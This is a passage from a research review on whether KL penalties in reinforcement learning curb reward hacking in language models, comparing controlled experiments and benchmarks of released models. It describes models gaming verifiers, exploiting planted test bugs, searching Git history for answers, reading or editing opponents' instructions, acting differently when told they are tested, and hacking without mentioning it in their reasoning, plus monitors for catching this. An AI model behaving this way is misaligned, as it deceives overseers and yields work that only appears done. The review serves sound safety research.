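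The two penalties differed more in simulated control tasks, where small changes to many actions can add up to a very different outcome. In a task of giving insulin to diabetic patients, a KL penalty on each action did not raise the true reward above the starting policy's. Penalizing differences in the situations the policy reached, as well as in its actions, raised it by about a third. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the choice between these penalties to matter for language models that use tools over many turns.

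### What the verifier's feedback can't settle

Changing the divergence doesn't remove a more basic limit. Moya and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct answers if its only feedback is the verifier's. The proof compares two possible worlds:

1. The verifier accepts two groups of responses, A and B. In one world, A is correct and B consists of errors. In the other, B is correct and A consists of errors.
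2. The verifier gives the same rewards in both worlds, so training produces the same samples, gradients and logs.
3. A method that uses only this record must therefore make the same update in both worlds.
4. An update that makes B rarer removes errors in one world and correct answers in the other. No update can make the errors rarer and keep all the correct answers in both.

By the same argument, no monitor can determine from the training record alone whether accepted errors exist, because the two worlds produce identical records however long training runs.

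The proof covers KL penalties, which depend on the policy and the reference, neither of which identifies which accepted responses are correct. Moya and colleagues point out that the penalty can limit how far the probability of hacking moves from the reference's value, by the same √(K/2) bound, but it doesn't determine whether that probability rises or falls. If training has already made the policy more accurate than the reference, pulling it back toward the reference increases errors, as in Li and colleagues' multiplication experiment.

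The theorem concerns guarantees that hold in every possible world, but developers usually know more than it assumes. For example, anyone who reads a program that stores the answers to its tests can see that it is a hack. A reference policy may also be informative in practice, since on most tasks a competent model probably gives more correct answers than wrong ones that the verifier accepts. A KL penalty relies on this, but neither its coefficient nor the verifier's rewards can confirm it.

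Training can get past this limit if it has some information about correctness from outside the verifier. Moya and colleagues repeated their digit-replacement experiment while auditing accepted responses for correctness, and adjusted each update to make the known hacks less probable without slowing the rise in the pass rate. Accuracy on test prompts was 2.2% without audits, 95.2% when they audited a quarter of accepted responses, and 97.2% when they audited all of them. The audits were always right, and the task had only one simple hack. Auditing a quarter of the responses in a large coding run would take far more work, and the auditors would make mistakes.

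## Does lowering the penalty raise reward hacking in controlled experiments?

In some controlled experiments, removing the KL penalty made reward hacking much worse, and in others it made little difference. Removing it did the most harm when a reward model or a small language model scored the responses. When a program checked answers against an answer key, models trained without the penalty did as well as those trained with it, or better. In coding tasks with planted exploits, models learned to cheat whether or not training included a penalty. Only a few experiments change the penalty and nothing else.

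### The same math problems with two kinds of reward

The most direct comparison comes from Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. In one set of runs, a program compared the final answer with the correct one. In the other, a Qwen2.5 judge with 1.5 billion parameters read the problem, the correct answer and the response, then rated the response's correctness from 1 to 5.

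All the runs used a variant of GRPO, with a reward of up to 2 points for correctness and up to 3 for following a prescribed layout. A wrong answer in the prescribed layout could therefore earn more than half of the maximum, even when a program checked the answers.

The table gives the percentage of test problems each model answered correctly. The figures for the trained 0.5-billion-parameter models are averages over three random seeds.

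| Training | 0.5B, program | 1.5B, program | 0.5B, judge | 1.5B, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 3.0 | 37.5 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| No regularization | 52.1 | 72.9 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty, coefficient 0.05 | 44.2 | 72.4 | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| Gradient regularization | 56.2 | 75.7 | 41.0 | 67.8 |

When Ackermann and colleagues trained the larger model against the judge without a penalty, it lost nearly all of its ability to solve the problems. Unregularized policies filled their responses with brackets and invented HTML tags, which the judge rated highly. In the smaller model's run, the judge's score rose sharply while true accuracy peaked early and then fell. With a KL penalty, the larger model did not collapse, and its accuracy rose well above the starting point.

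With the program, the penalty lowered the smaller model's score by 8 points, far more than the variation between seeds, and made no real difference to the larger model's score.

The evidence is weaker than the 54-point gap suggests. That gap comes from the larger model, for which the paper does not report the number of seeds. For the smaller model with a judge, the penalty added only 3.5 points, and the standard deviations were 3.8 points without it and 1.7 with it, so the difference could be due to chance.

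It is also uncertain how much the penalty hurts a model when a program checks its answers. Ackermann and colleagues took the coefficient from their RLHF experiments without tuning it for math, and it is far larger than DeepSeek-R1's 0.001. They also put the penalty in the loss, where GRPO's usual estimator distorts the gradient. A smaller or better-computed penalty might have hurt the 0.5-billion-parameter model less.

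Ackermann and colleagues argue that even the program-checked runs involved a kind of hacking. The smaller model scored higher on layout but got fewer answers right without regularization than with gradient regularization. They also trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on MATH, a harder set of problems. Between steps 250 and 1,000, its accuracy rose from 87.0% to 87.9% on the easiest fifth of the test problems and fell from 15.2% to 14.3% on the hardest fifth. This looks more like uneven learning than cheating, and they did not run a KL-penalized model on MATH for comparison.

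### How gradient regularization works

Gradient regularization gave the highest accuracy in every column of the table, even though it uses no reference model and doesn't limit how far the policy moves. It changes the objective to

E[r] − γ · ‖∇E[r]‖²

The gradient ∇E[r] lists how much the average reward changes with each of the model's weights, and ‖∇E[r]‖² is the sum of the squares of those numbers. The coefficient γ sets the strength of the penalty, which favors policies whose average reward changes little when the weights change slightly.

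The method assumes that a judge's mistakes often form narrow peaks in the reward. For example, a few stray brackets can raise the score a lot without changing the response's meaning. Two responses that mean nearly the same thing should have about the same true quality, so a judge that scores them very differently must be wrong about at least one. Training is never exactly at the top of a peak, where the gradient is zero, and on a narrow peak the gradient grows quickly a short distance away.

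Computing the new term exactly would require second derivatives. Ackermann and colleagues approximate it in four steps:

1. Compute the gradient g of the training loss on a batch of responses.
2. Move the weights a small distance, ε · g, in the direction that makes the loss slightly worse.
3. Compute the gradient again at that point, using the same responses. Call it g′.
4. Return to the original weights and update them with g + γ · (g′ − g)/ε.

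In the GSM8K runs, γ and ε were both 0.001, so the last expression reduces to g′, and each update used the gradient at a slightly worse version of the policy. This requires a second gradient computation, which raised the time for an update from 60 to 150 milliseconds in one setup. The added 90 milliseconds was negligible because generating the responses took 7.4 seconds.

Ackermann and colleagues prove a link between flat maxima and accurate rewards, but the proof assumes that responses vary continuously and that true reward changes smoothly with them. Neither assumption strictly holds for text. The researchers also warn that the method could steer training toward a reward error that is broad and flat. Such an error might occur in a test suite that accepts a certain trick no matter how the model writes it, but their experiments didn't include such a case.

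Some of gradient regularization's lead over the KL penalty may come from tuning. In the math experiments, the gradient-regularized runs used a higher learning rate than the others. Ackermann and colleagues tried both rates with gradient regularization and with no regularization, but don't report trying both with the KL penalty. Still, the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 67.8% with nothing holding it near its starting point, so a policy can avoid fooling a judge without staying close to its reference.

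A stronger, 4-billion-parameter judge also helped. An unregularized policy trained with it matched a policy trained with gradient regularization on the weak judge's scores.

### When the reward model learned from preferences

Ackermann and colleagues also compared the methods in ordinary RLHF, using AlpacaFarm, a dataset of general instructions. In place of human labelers, GPT-4.1 nano supplied the preferences for training the reward model and later compared the trained policy's answers with reference answers. The table gives the percentage of these comparisons that the policy won.

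| Training | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8 | 20.6 | 26.3 |
| No regularization | 12.8 | 21.7 | 44.2 |
| KL penalty | 16.9 | 27.6 | 52.8 |
| KL penalty with reference resets | 17.4 | 27.1 | 49.2 |
| Gradient regularization | 18.5 | 29.2 | 59.2 |

Models trained without regularization had win rates 4 to 9 percentage points lower than those trained with a KL penalty, and the two smaller unregularized models barely improved. This is a fairer test of the penalty than the math experiment, because Ackermann and colleagues searched for the best coefficient at each model size.

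They also stopped every run early, based on its win rate during training. If the penalty worked only like early stopping, as it did in Gao and colleagues' experiment, the unregularized runs should have come close to the penalized ones. Either the penalty did something here that early stopping couldn't, or the stopping rule missed the best checkpoint.

The reward model and the starting policy affected the win rate more than the choice of regularizer did. Ackermann and colleagues repeated the whole 1.5-billion-parameter pipeline with two more pairs of starting policy and reward model. The win rate with a KL penalty ranged from 25.1% to 38.5% across the three setups. Within each setup, the win rates for the KL penalty, resets and gradient regularization differed by at most 6 points. Resets did slightly better than gradient regularization with the most accurate reward model, but worse with the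 other two.

Another experiment shows that the coefficient alone doesn't determine how much a policy overoptimizes. Ackermann and colleagues trained policies to summarize Reddit posts and used a larger "gold" reward model as the true reward. A 1-billion-parameter Pythia model beat the reference summaries 62.2% of the time with a fixed reference model and a tuned coefficient, and 78.1% of the time with a reference model reset every 200 steps. Resets also helped a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model and a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, by 8 and 16 points, but not a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, which won about 82% of comparisons either way.

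They then compared a coefficient of 0.3 with resets to a coefficient of 0.06 without them. After five rounds, the two have the same theoretical optimum, since 0.3 divided by 5 is 0.06. At the matching point in training, the two runs had roughly the same proxy reward, but the run with resets had a much higher gold reward. Ackermann and colleagues attribute this to the later steps of each round, when the reward had stopped rising. During those steps, the gradient shrank and the reward model's predictions for the policy's own responses became more accurate.

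### A sweep over coefficients in hackable coding tasks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested the KL penalty by training four open models on competitive programming problems where cheating was easy. Two were Olmo models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and two were GPT-OSS models, with 20 and 120 billion. The institute built three weaknesses into the environment, each of which let a program pass its tests without solving the problem. It described the weaknesses in the prompt and told the models not to use them.

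The institute trained each model with KL coefficients of 0, 0.005 and 0.02. All four models learned to hack with most of these coefficients. The institute also ran a sweep on the larger Olmo model, adding a coefficient of 0.1 and varying how the prompt described the weaknesses. In this sweep, lower coefficients made the model learn to hack faster. The penalty therefore seems to have slowed hacking without reliably preventing it.

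This roughly fits the theory, because at a coefficient of 0.02 even a one-in-a-million exploit incurs only a small penalty compared with the reward for passing. The exploits were probably much more common than that from the start, since the prompt explained them. Honest success was rare because UK AISI had selected problems that the model solved less than 2% of the time. UK AISI also found that the penalty made up only about 2–3% of the training loss at this coefficient.

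A coefficient of zero didn't guarantee hacking either. In another set of runs without a penalty, the institute taught the models about the exploits through additional training documents instead of the prompt. Both Olmo models learned to hack, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

The main sweep apparently had one run per model and coefficient, so it can't show small effects of the penalty on how often a model ends up hacking. In a follow-up with three seeds of the larger Olmo model and one run of a Qwen model, UK AISI found that models trained with the penalty more often hacked without mentioning it in their written reasoning.

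### Studies that keep the penalty fixed

Other studies produce reward hacking under a single penalty setting and vary something else, such as the verifier or the starting model. They show how much these factors can change hacking, but they can't measure the effect of the penalty.

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle that involves combining given numbers to reach a target. A model could pass by solving the puzzle or by altering the files that define and check it. A separate program that did not affect the reward checked whether the arithmetic was right. Eight models with 3 to 8 billion parameters went straight into reinforcement learning, and only two learned to cheat.

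Khalifa and colleagues then fine-tuned models on solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini before reinforcement learning. They had kept every solution that passed the tests, and about 1.2% of those (roughly 190 of 15,599) were cheats. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, which hadn't learned to cheat before, cheated in 85% of its sampled responses after this fine-tuning and the same reinforcement learning. When Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheats from the fine-tuning data and repeated the reinforcement learning, cheating stayed near zero and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles.

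Their list of training settings doesn't include a KL coefficient. The reinforcement learning was identical in both cases, so the coefficient can't explain the difference between them. The experiment also can't show whether a stronger penalty would have prevented the cheating.

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) changed only the verifier. Their models had to infer a logical rule from examples, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car." A weak verifier checked only that the answer gave the right label for every example, so a model could pass by listing the labels. A stronger verifier renamed the trains and cars before checking, which made such lists fail without affecting real rules.

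Helff and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model once with a weak verifier and once with a stronger one. With the weak verifier, the two verifiers' scores rose together until around step 250 and then split, reaching a gap of about 3.5 points out of 10 by step 500. With the stronger verifier, the gap stayed near zero. They used the default Olmo 3 recipe, which has no KL penalty, and don't state a coefficient of their own. Their result shows that training without a KL penalty doesn't lead to this hack when the verifier rejects it. They didn't test whether a penalty would have helped with the weak verifier.

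For EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, researchers built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit and trained Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters on them. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits. Many of the apparent hacks were genuine attempts with bugs that weak tests missed.

Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, studied a milder problem in medical question answering, where models skipped the required reasoning or put it in the wrong place. To fix this, they deducted points for both. Their training loss has no KL term, so this study also doesn't test whether a penalty would have helped.

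| Study | KL coefficient | What differed between runs | Why it can't isolate the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khalifa and colleagues | none listed | starting model and its fine-tuning data | same reinforcement learning settings throughout |
| Helff and colleagues | Olmo 3 default, no penalty | verifier | no run with a penalty |
| EleutherAI | none given | prompts, exploits and training settings | no comparison of coefficients |
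| Tarek and Beheshti | no KL term in the loss | reward function | no run with a penalty |

### Comparing the experiments

The penalty's benefits appear mainly with learned rewards. Laidlaw and colleagues' RLHF experiment agrees with the AlpacaFarm results. Without a penalty, true reward fell far below the starting policy's, while with the best penalty it rose slightly. But a learned reward doesn't always require a strong penalty. In Raychev and colleagues' creative-writing experiment, which also used a language model as the judge, the smallest of five penalty coefficients gave the best policy.

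The grader's accuracy probably explains part of this variation. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained policies on medical and science questions, using a language model to grade which criteria on a list each response met. A panel of other models judged the same criteria as a reference. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the share of newly credited criteria that the panel rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel much more often, and using it as the grader reduced hacking but didn't eliminate it.

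For program-checked rewards, the kind of error matters as well as the number. Li and colleagues cite work by Plesner and colleagues in which verifier noise of up to 20% changed validation reward by no more than one point. Errors that consistently favor one kind of response are more dangerous than errors with no pattern, which give a policy little to learn from. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) compared training on an exact reward with training on deliberately degraded verifiers. Training on one overly lenient verifier lowered the true reward in every replication run, and a second verifier was hacked even more.

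*Countdown-Code* has the best evidence on how the frequency of the hack in the starting model affects later cheating. Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned three 3-billion-parameter models on 2,000 examples each and varied only the share of examples that showed cheating, from 5% to 20%. Higher shares made cheating appear earlier. In one Qwen model, cheating leveled off at 19% of responses with the lowest share and at 45% to 52% with the two higher shares. A Llama model reached about 80% with every share, but got there sooner with higher ones.

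Describing exploits in the prompt probably has a similar effect, since it makes the model more likely to try them. This could explain why UK AISI's models learned to hack readily while EleutherAI's didn't, although the two projects also used different models and tasks.

The experiments show no consistent relationship between model size and reward hacking. Ackermann and colleagues' larger model collapsed more completely than the smaller one under the judge, and UK AISI's models learned to hack at every size from 7 to 120 billion parameters. In *Countdown-Code*, the 7- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen models cheated far more than most smaller models after the main round of fine-tuning, but an 8-billion-parameter Llama model hardly cheated. Khalifa and colleagues also trained all the weights of the smaller models but only small added components in the larger ones, so their comparison does not separate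 the effect of size from that of the training method.

Most of the striking results come from single runs or from runs with no stated number of seeds. This is a serious weakness because hacking can vary enormously between runs with identical settings, as it did in Li and colleagues' multiplication experiment. Comparing only one run per setting in that experiment could have made almost any change in the training settings look helpful or harmful.

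### Why the penalty may help in some tasks and not others

No study has tested why the results split this way, so the following explanation is an inference. A KL penalty probably helps when the starting model seldom hacks and honest responses can earn most of the reward. It probably fails when hacking is nearly the only way to earn reward and the starting model already hacks some of the time. If the verifier can't be exploited, there is no hacking to prevent, and the penalty can only slow learning.

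The math experiment with the judge fits the first case. The 1.5-billion-parameter model already solved 37.5% of the problems and could earn high scores on those honestly. Fooling the judge raised its score only on problems it would otherwise have failed, and filling responses with brackets and tags moved it far from the reference model. A moderate penalty could plausibly be enough to favor honest answers. The smaller model initially solved only 3% of the problems, and the penalty helped it much less.

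UK AISI's coding tasks fit the second case. Honest attempts almost always failed, and an exploit could raise the pass rate from under 2% to nearly 100%. The penalty also pulls the policy toward the starting model's mix of honest successes and exploits, which helps little if most of its successes are already exploits.

Li and colleagues likewise conclude from their multiplication experiment that the penalty helps only when the starting model's mix is better than the one training would reach. They also suggest that studies disagree because some hacks work on many prompts and others on only a few. That probably matters in general, but it doesn't explain why the penalty made a large difference with the judge and not on the coding tasks. Stray brackets could fool the judge on many different problems, and UK AISI's exploits worked on all of its problems.

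The effect of a penalty also depends on training length. If a run ends before the policy finds outputs that the judge wrongly scores highly, the penalty slows useful learning without preventing any hacking.

*Countdown-Code* would be a good setting for testing the explanation, because its fine-tuning data control how often the starting model cheats and a program measures the true reward exactly. An experiment could vary both the share of cheating examples in that data and the KL coefficient, and run each combination with many seeds. If the explanation is right, a moderate penalty should reduce cheating most on puzzles that the model can often solve and rarely cheats on at the start. On puzzles it almost never solves, the same penalty should delay cheating but not stop it.

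## Does reward hacking in released models track their KL choices?

Published evidence is insufficient to determine whether reward hacking in released models tracks their KL choices. Evaluations from 2026 include several models whose training recipes have no KL penalty toward the starting model, and their hacking rates vary widely. But the evaluations appear to include no model with a published KL coefficient above zero for comparison.

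### What would a fair comparison need?

A fair comparison would test models with known KL coefficients on the same tasks under the same instructions. Developers would need to disclose the coefficient for the version tested. They would also need to disclose which policy the penalty is measured against, because a penalty toward the previous policy doesn't limit total drift. The best design would compare two checkpoints that a developer trained identically except for the coefficient, but no large developer appears to have released such a pair.

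An evaluator also needs about 680 runs of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between hacking rates of 10% and 15%. Models from different developers differ in data, environments and training length as well as in the penalty, so each recipe gives only one observation about the penalty, no matter how many times an evaluator runs the model.

The hacks are easier to measure. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) tests models on text games such as Wordle and gives them access to a mock file system containing planted opportunities to hack. A program records a hack whenever a model reads a hidden answer, exploits a planted bug, or reads or edits its opponent's instructions. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) applies the method to a benchmark of command-line and coding tasks. A developer with a matched pair of checkpoints could therefore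 test them on realistic work.

### Twelve models on the same games

An experiment by Roth and colleagues shows how much a hacking rate depends on the test. Five models played Wordle with the answer stored in a file. The experiment had six levels of difficulty in getting the answer, with 30 runs per level. At the lowest level, the prompt gave the file's location. At the next, a model had to list the contents of its directory to find the file, and at the highest it had to find the file among many decoys and decrypt it.

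Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.6-plus hacked in every run at the lowest level, where the prompt pointed to the answer, and in none at any higher level. The other three models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, hacked less often as the file became harder to reach. Kimi K2.5 had the same weights and training history at every level, so neither can explain the change in its hacking rate.

The main benchmark covers 12 models and four types of hack. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each model hacked. A dash in the last column means the recipes surveyed earlier give no KL choice for that model.

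| Model | Hidden answer | Planted bug | Reading opponent's instructions | Editing opponent's instructions | Average | Penalty toward the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 56.3 | 32 | 25.7 | 0 | 28.5 | – |
| GLM-5.1 | 10 | 28 | 60.0 | 5.7 | 25.9 | none in GLM-5 |
| GPT-5 Codex | 23.6 | 40 | 26.5 | 2.9 | 23.3 | – |
| Qwen3.6-plus | 12 | 50 | 28.6 | 0 | 22.7 | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2 | 8 | 34.3 | 31.4 | 20.2 | – |
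| Kimi K2.5 | 1.8 | 40 | 31.4 | 2.9 | 19.0 | none; penalty toward the previous policy |
| o3 | 29.1 | 35 | 0 | 0 | 16.0 | – |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 11 | 44 | 0 | 0 | 13.8 | – |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 10.0 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8 | 36 | 0 | 0 | 9.5 | – |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0 | 36 | 0 | 0 | 9.0 | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 28 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 8.5 | – |

Kimi K2.5 is the only model with a published training recipe for the version tested. Including GLM-5.1 requires assuming that it kept GLM-5's KL coefficient of zero. Both models had hacking rates above the 12-model average of 17.2%, but this isn't evidence against dropping the penalty, because any of the other ten may have been trained without one too.

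The difference between the two matched models isn't useful evidence either. Judging from the percentages, each model had only about 25 to 55 runs per type of hack, so chance could produce a 7-point gap between their averages. The direction of the difference also varied by type of hack, with Kimi K2.5 exploiting planted bugs more often and GLM-5.1 reading its opponent's instructions about twice as often.

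A recorded hack doesn't always mean the model was trying to cheat. Roth and colleagues note that a model may open a file out of curiosity, and their standard prompts didn't say whether reading other files was allowed. But their published reasoning traces include clear cases in which a model stated the rules and then decided to break them.

### Do coding tests show a pattern?

In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave nine models 20 hard tasks from the code of Linux, FFmpeg and LLVM. The models had no network access, and Gui had removed every later version of the code, so there were no answers to find. Gui counted the models' attempts to find them anyway. Some models looked for later commits in the repository, others searched Git's raw storage, and others searched the rest of the disk.

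Nearly every model made such attempts, mostly on the harder tasks. Gui doesn't rank the models, but the attempts on the FFmpeg and LLVM tasks can be counted from the published results. This count leaves out one build problem, where Gui considers a search of installed packages reasonable. On the other nine tasks, Kimi K2.7 Code made no attempts. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 made them on three tasks each, GLM-5.3 Flash on five, and two MiniMax models on eight each. Apart from the package search, Claude Opus 4.8 made none on any of the 20 tasks.

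All the Kimi and GLM models in this count probably trained without a penalty for diverging from the starting model, yet they ranged from zero to five tasks. Gui ran each model only three times per task and counted actions as mild as listing the system's header files, so small differences mean little. But the spread shows that models trained without the penalty can behave very differently on the same tasks.

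*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested two models whose published training recipes treat the reference model differently. DeepSeek-V3.2 kept a KL term whose strength varied by domain, while Kimi K2.5 was penalized only for moving away from its previous policy. Agents wrote whole programs, such as a database, using visible tests that checked one feature at a time. Hidden tests combined the features, and the gap between the two pass rates measured hacking.

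This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the KL penalty. DeepSeek didn't publish its coefficient for coding, which could have been zero, and the two models differ in almost everything else. Honest programs with bugs also count as hacks in this gap. Zhao and colleagues relate the gap to general ability and program size, not to how developers trained the models.

A test by the security company Gray Swan comes closest to suggesting a pattern. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test runs agents through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up disk space deleted a file that another team was still using. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists 20 models, with a rate of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато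 менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that open models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst.

Two of the developers with poor results, Z.ai (GLM) and Moonshot (Kimi), are known to have dropped the penalty toward the starting model. But Grok 4.7 (50.9%) and Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8%), two closed models with undisclosed recipes, did even worse. The best results came from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose KL choices are also unknown. If they dropped the penalty too, the apparent link between dropping it and reward hacking would disappear.

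Rates also vary greatly within one company. Gray Swan measured 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen and 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon, both far below the rate for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google hasn't disclosed whether its use of a KL penalty changed between these models.

These evaluations include four Kimi versions and three GLM versions that can be linked to training recipes without a KL penalty toward the starting model, though the link for the GLM versions is inferred from GLM-5. There are no usable comparisons between models with different known KL coefficients, so nobody can calculate a correlation between the coefficient and reward hacking.

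### Low measured rates may not carry over to real work

Some models behave differently when told that they are being tested. In work it describes as very tentative, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) added one line to a prompt telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate in that environment fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%.

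On a wider set of environments, peralice measured cheating rates of about 10% for Fable 5.2 and 30% for Claude Opus 5.5. On Gray Swan's test, both models had a rate of 4.1%, according to InternetUA. When results for one company's models vary this much between tests, a difference between companies on one test is weak evidence about the effect of a single training setting.

cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites a related figure from Anthropic's own audits. Awareness of being tested shaped a choice by Claude Mythos 5.2 in 43% of the audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema criticizes the company for giving little indication of how much this changed the model's behavior, or in which direction.

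### What developers report about their own training

Anthropic studied hacks from its own production training in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025), training models in coding environments with known exploits. UK AISI, which replicated this work in coding experiments with open models, writes that the exploits had existed in Anthropic's real environments. The exploits were easy to use, and the same few worked on every problem.

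Shared weights should spread a hack most readily under these conditions, as in Li and colleagues' multiplication experiment. The conditions don't show that the KL penalty played a role, because outsiders don't know whether Anthropic used one.

Later results from Anthropic show lower hacking rates in newer models. *Reward Hacking*, an unofficial digest of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model hacked on 37.5% of coding problems with no legitimate solution, compared with 45.0% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. With a prompt against hacking, the rates fell to 20.0% and 37.5%. On impossible tasks that involved operating a computer's graphical interface, the prompt cut Mythos Preview's rate from 13.3% to 3.8%, but Opus 4.6's rate was higher with the prompt (31.6%) than without it (24.0%).

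These accounts describe exploits and give rates but don't tie either to a KL coefficient, so they don't show that the penalty causes or remedies reward hacking. In its Kimi reports, Moonshot counters hacking with checks and rubrics, not the KL penalty.

### How could a correlation arise if the penalty had no effect?

Suppose future disclosures showed that models trained without a penalty hack more. At least five other changes could explain this.

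**Agentic coding.** Developers moved toward training agents during the same period that many dropped the penalty. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes hacks that exploit surface features, reasoning shortcuts, the grader, or the environment itself. A chat model without tools can't rewrite a test file or search a disk. Suppose every model hacks on 1% of chat tasks and 10% of coding tasks, whatever its KL coefficient. An older recipe with a penalty and 10% coding tasks would then lead to hacking on 1.9% of tasks, and a newer one with no penalty and 80% coding tasks would lead to hacking on 8.2%, even though the penalty made no difference.

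**Some models may hack more because their training environments were easier to exploit.** Developers often build coding tasks by copying a public repository and resetting it to an earlier date. If they don't remove the later history, the copy still contains the fix, and training rewards a model for looking in that history, with or without a KL penalty. Gui thinks the tested models learned to search for answers this way, and points out that different models use similar sequences of commands. This is plausible, but Gui didn't test it by training a model on copies of the same tasks with and without the later history. If developers that dropped the penalty also built environments faster and checked them less carefully, their models would hack more even if dropping the penalty had no effect.

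**Longer training** gives a policy more chances to find a rare exploit. A one-in-a-million hack has a 12% chance of appearing in a run as long as TMax's and an 86% chance in 2 million responses. Recipes designed for long runs also tend to drop the penalty or reset the reference, so hacking caused by longer training would look like an effect of the missing penalty.

Models tend to hack when they can't solve a task honestly. Roth and colleagues found that hacking rates rose with task difficulty for most models and games. Zhao and colleagues found larger gaps for weaker models, and the worst gaps grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size. The developers that publish their KL choices mostly release open models, which tend to be weaker than the best closed ones. Their models may therefore hack more on hard tasks because they fail more often, regardless of their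 KL choices.

Capability can also have the opposite effect, because a stronger model can find exploits that a weaker one would miss. In Roth and colleagues' results, Gemma 4 31B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 hacked at almost the same rate (9.0% and 9.5%), but Gemma won 39.6% of the games in which it didn't hack, compared with 58.3% for Claude. Comparing models with equal benchmark scores would not fully remove this confounder, because hacking can raise those scores too.

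Fine-tuning on another model's solutions can teach a model to hack before reinforcement learning begins. In *Countdown-Code*, a few cheating solutions in the fine-tuning data had this effect. If developers that drop the KL penalty also do more of this fine-tuning, their models will start out with more hacks. A KL penalty toward such a starting model would help preserve the hacks.

A penalty can also distort comparisons by making models less likely to mention a hack in their reasoning, as it did in UK AISI's experiments. Suppose two models both hack in 40% of runs, but the one trained without a penalty mentions the hack in 90% of those runs and the one trained with a penalty mentions it in 30%. An evaluator who relies on the written reasoning would record hacking rates of 36% and 12%, and would wrongly conclude that the penalty prevented two-thirds of the hacks. Roth and colleagues avoid this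 problem by planting hacks and using a program to check what the model does.

### What do developers rely on instead?

Sealing the environment is the most direct defense. Gui describes removing later commits, deleting leftover Git objects, blocking the network and running agents in disposable containers. Gui also cites a report by the coding company Cursor that most of one frontier model's successful fixes came from retrieving the existing answer, and that blocking access to Git history and the web substantially lowered the model's score.

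Sealing an environment makes hacks fail, but it doesn't stop models from attempting them. The models in Gui's test kept searching even though there was nothing to find. Sealing should reduce attempts more during training, because a failed hack then earns no reward. Helff and colleagues' result with a stronger verifier supports this.

Instructions against cheating have the most published measurements. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts and audited all 1,518 records individually. With the ordinary prompt, 37.1% of passes involved cheating. The strictest prompt listed forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant failure. It cut the overall cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more under stricter instructions. Cheating also shifted from web searches toward probing the test's infrastructure. In Roth and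 colleagues' games, explicit bans reduced hacking in all five models tested but did not eliminate it.

These are large effects for a change that requires no retraining, though each combination of model, task and prompt in Kouremetis's study had only one run. A ban also works only if the model follows it, and UK AISI's models learned to ignore theirs during reinforcement learning.

Developers can remove the reward for hacks they detect during training, but detection is hard when an agent runs hundreds of commands. *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准* (杨, 2026) reports a test of automated detectors on 169 records of AI agents doing research tasks. Meta's researchers collected the records, 41 with natural hacks and 128 with inserted ones. The records averaged 264 commands, and typically only one was a hack. The best detector, Claude Opus 5, reached an F1 score of 64.88 out of 100 at identifying the exact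 commands. F1 combines the share of hacks found with the share of alarms that are correct. A detector with both at 65% would miss about a third of the hacks, and about a third of its alarms would be false.

Many monitors also read the model's written reasoning, which a KL penalty can make less informative. In UK AISI's follow-up experiments, applying the penalty only to the final code roughly halved the rate at which reasoning and behavior disagreed. Deducting a small amount of reward whenever a judge found such a mismatch nearly eliminated these mismatches. UK AISI warns that a model might learn to satisfy the judge, since the judge's verdict becomes part of the reward.
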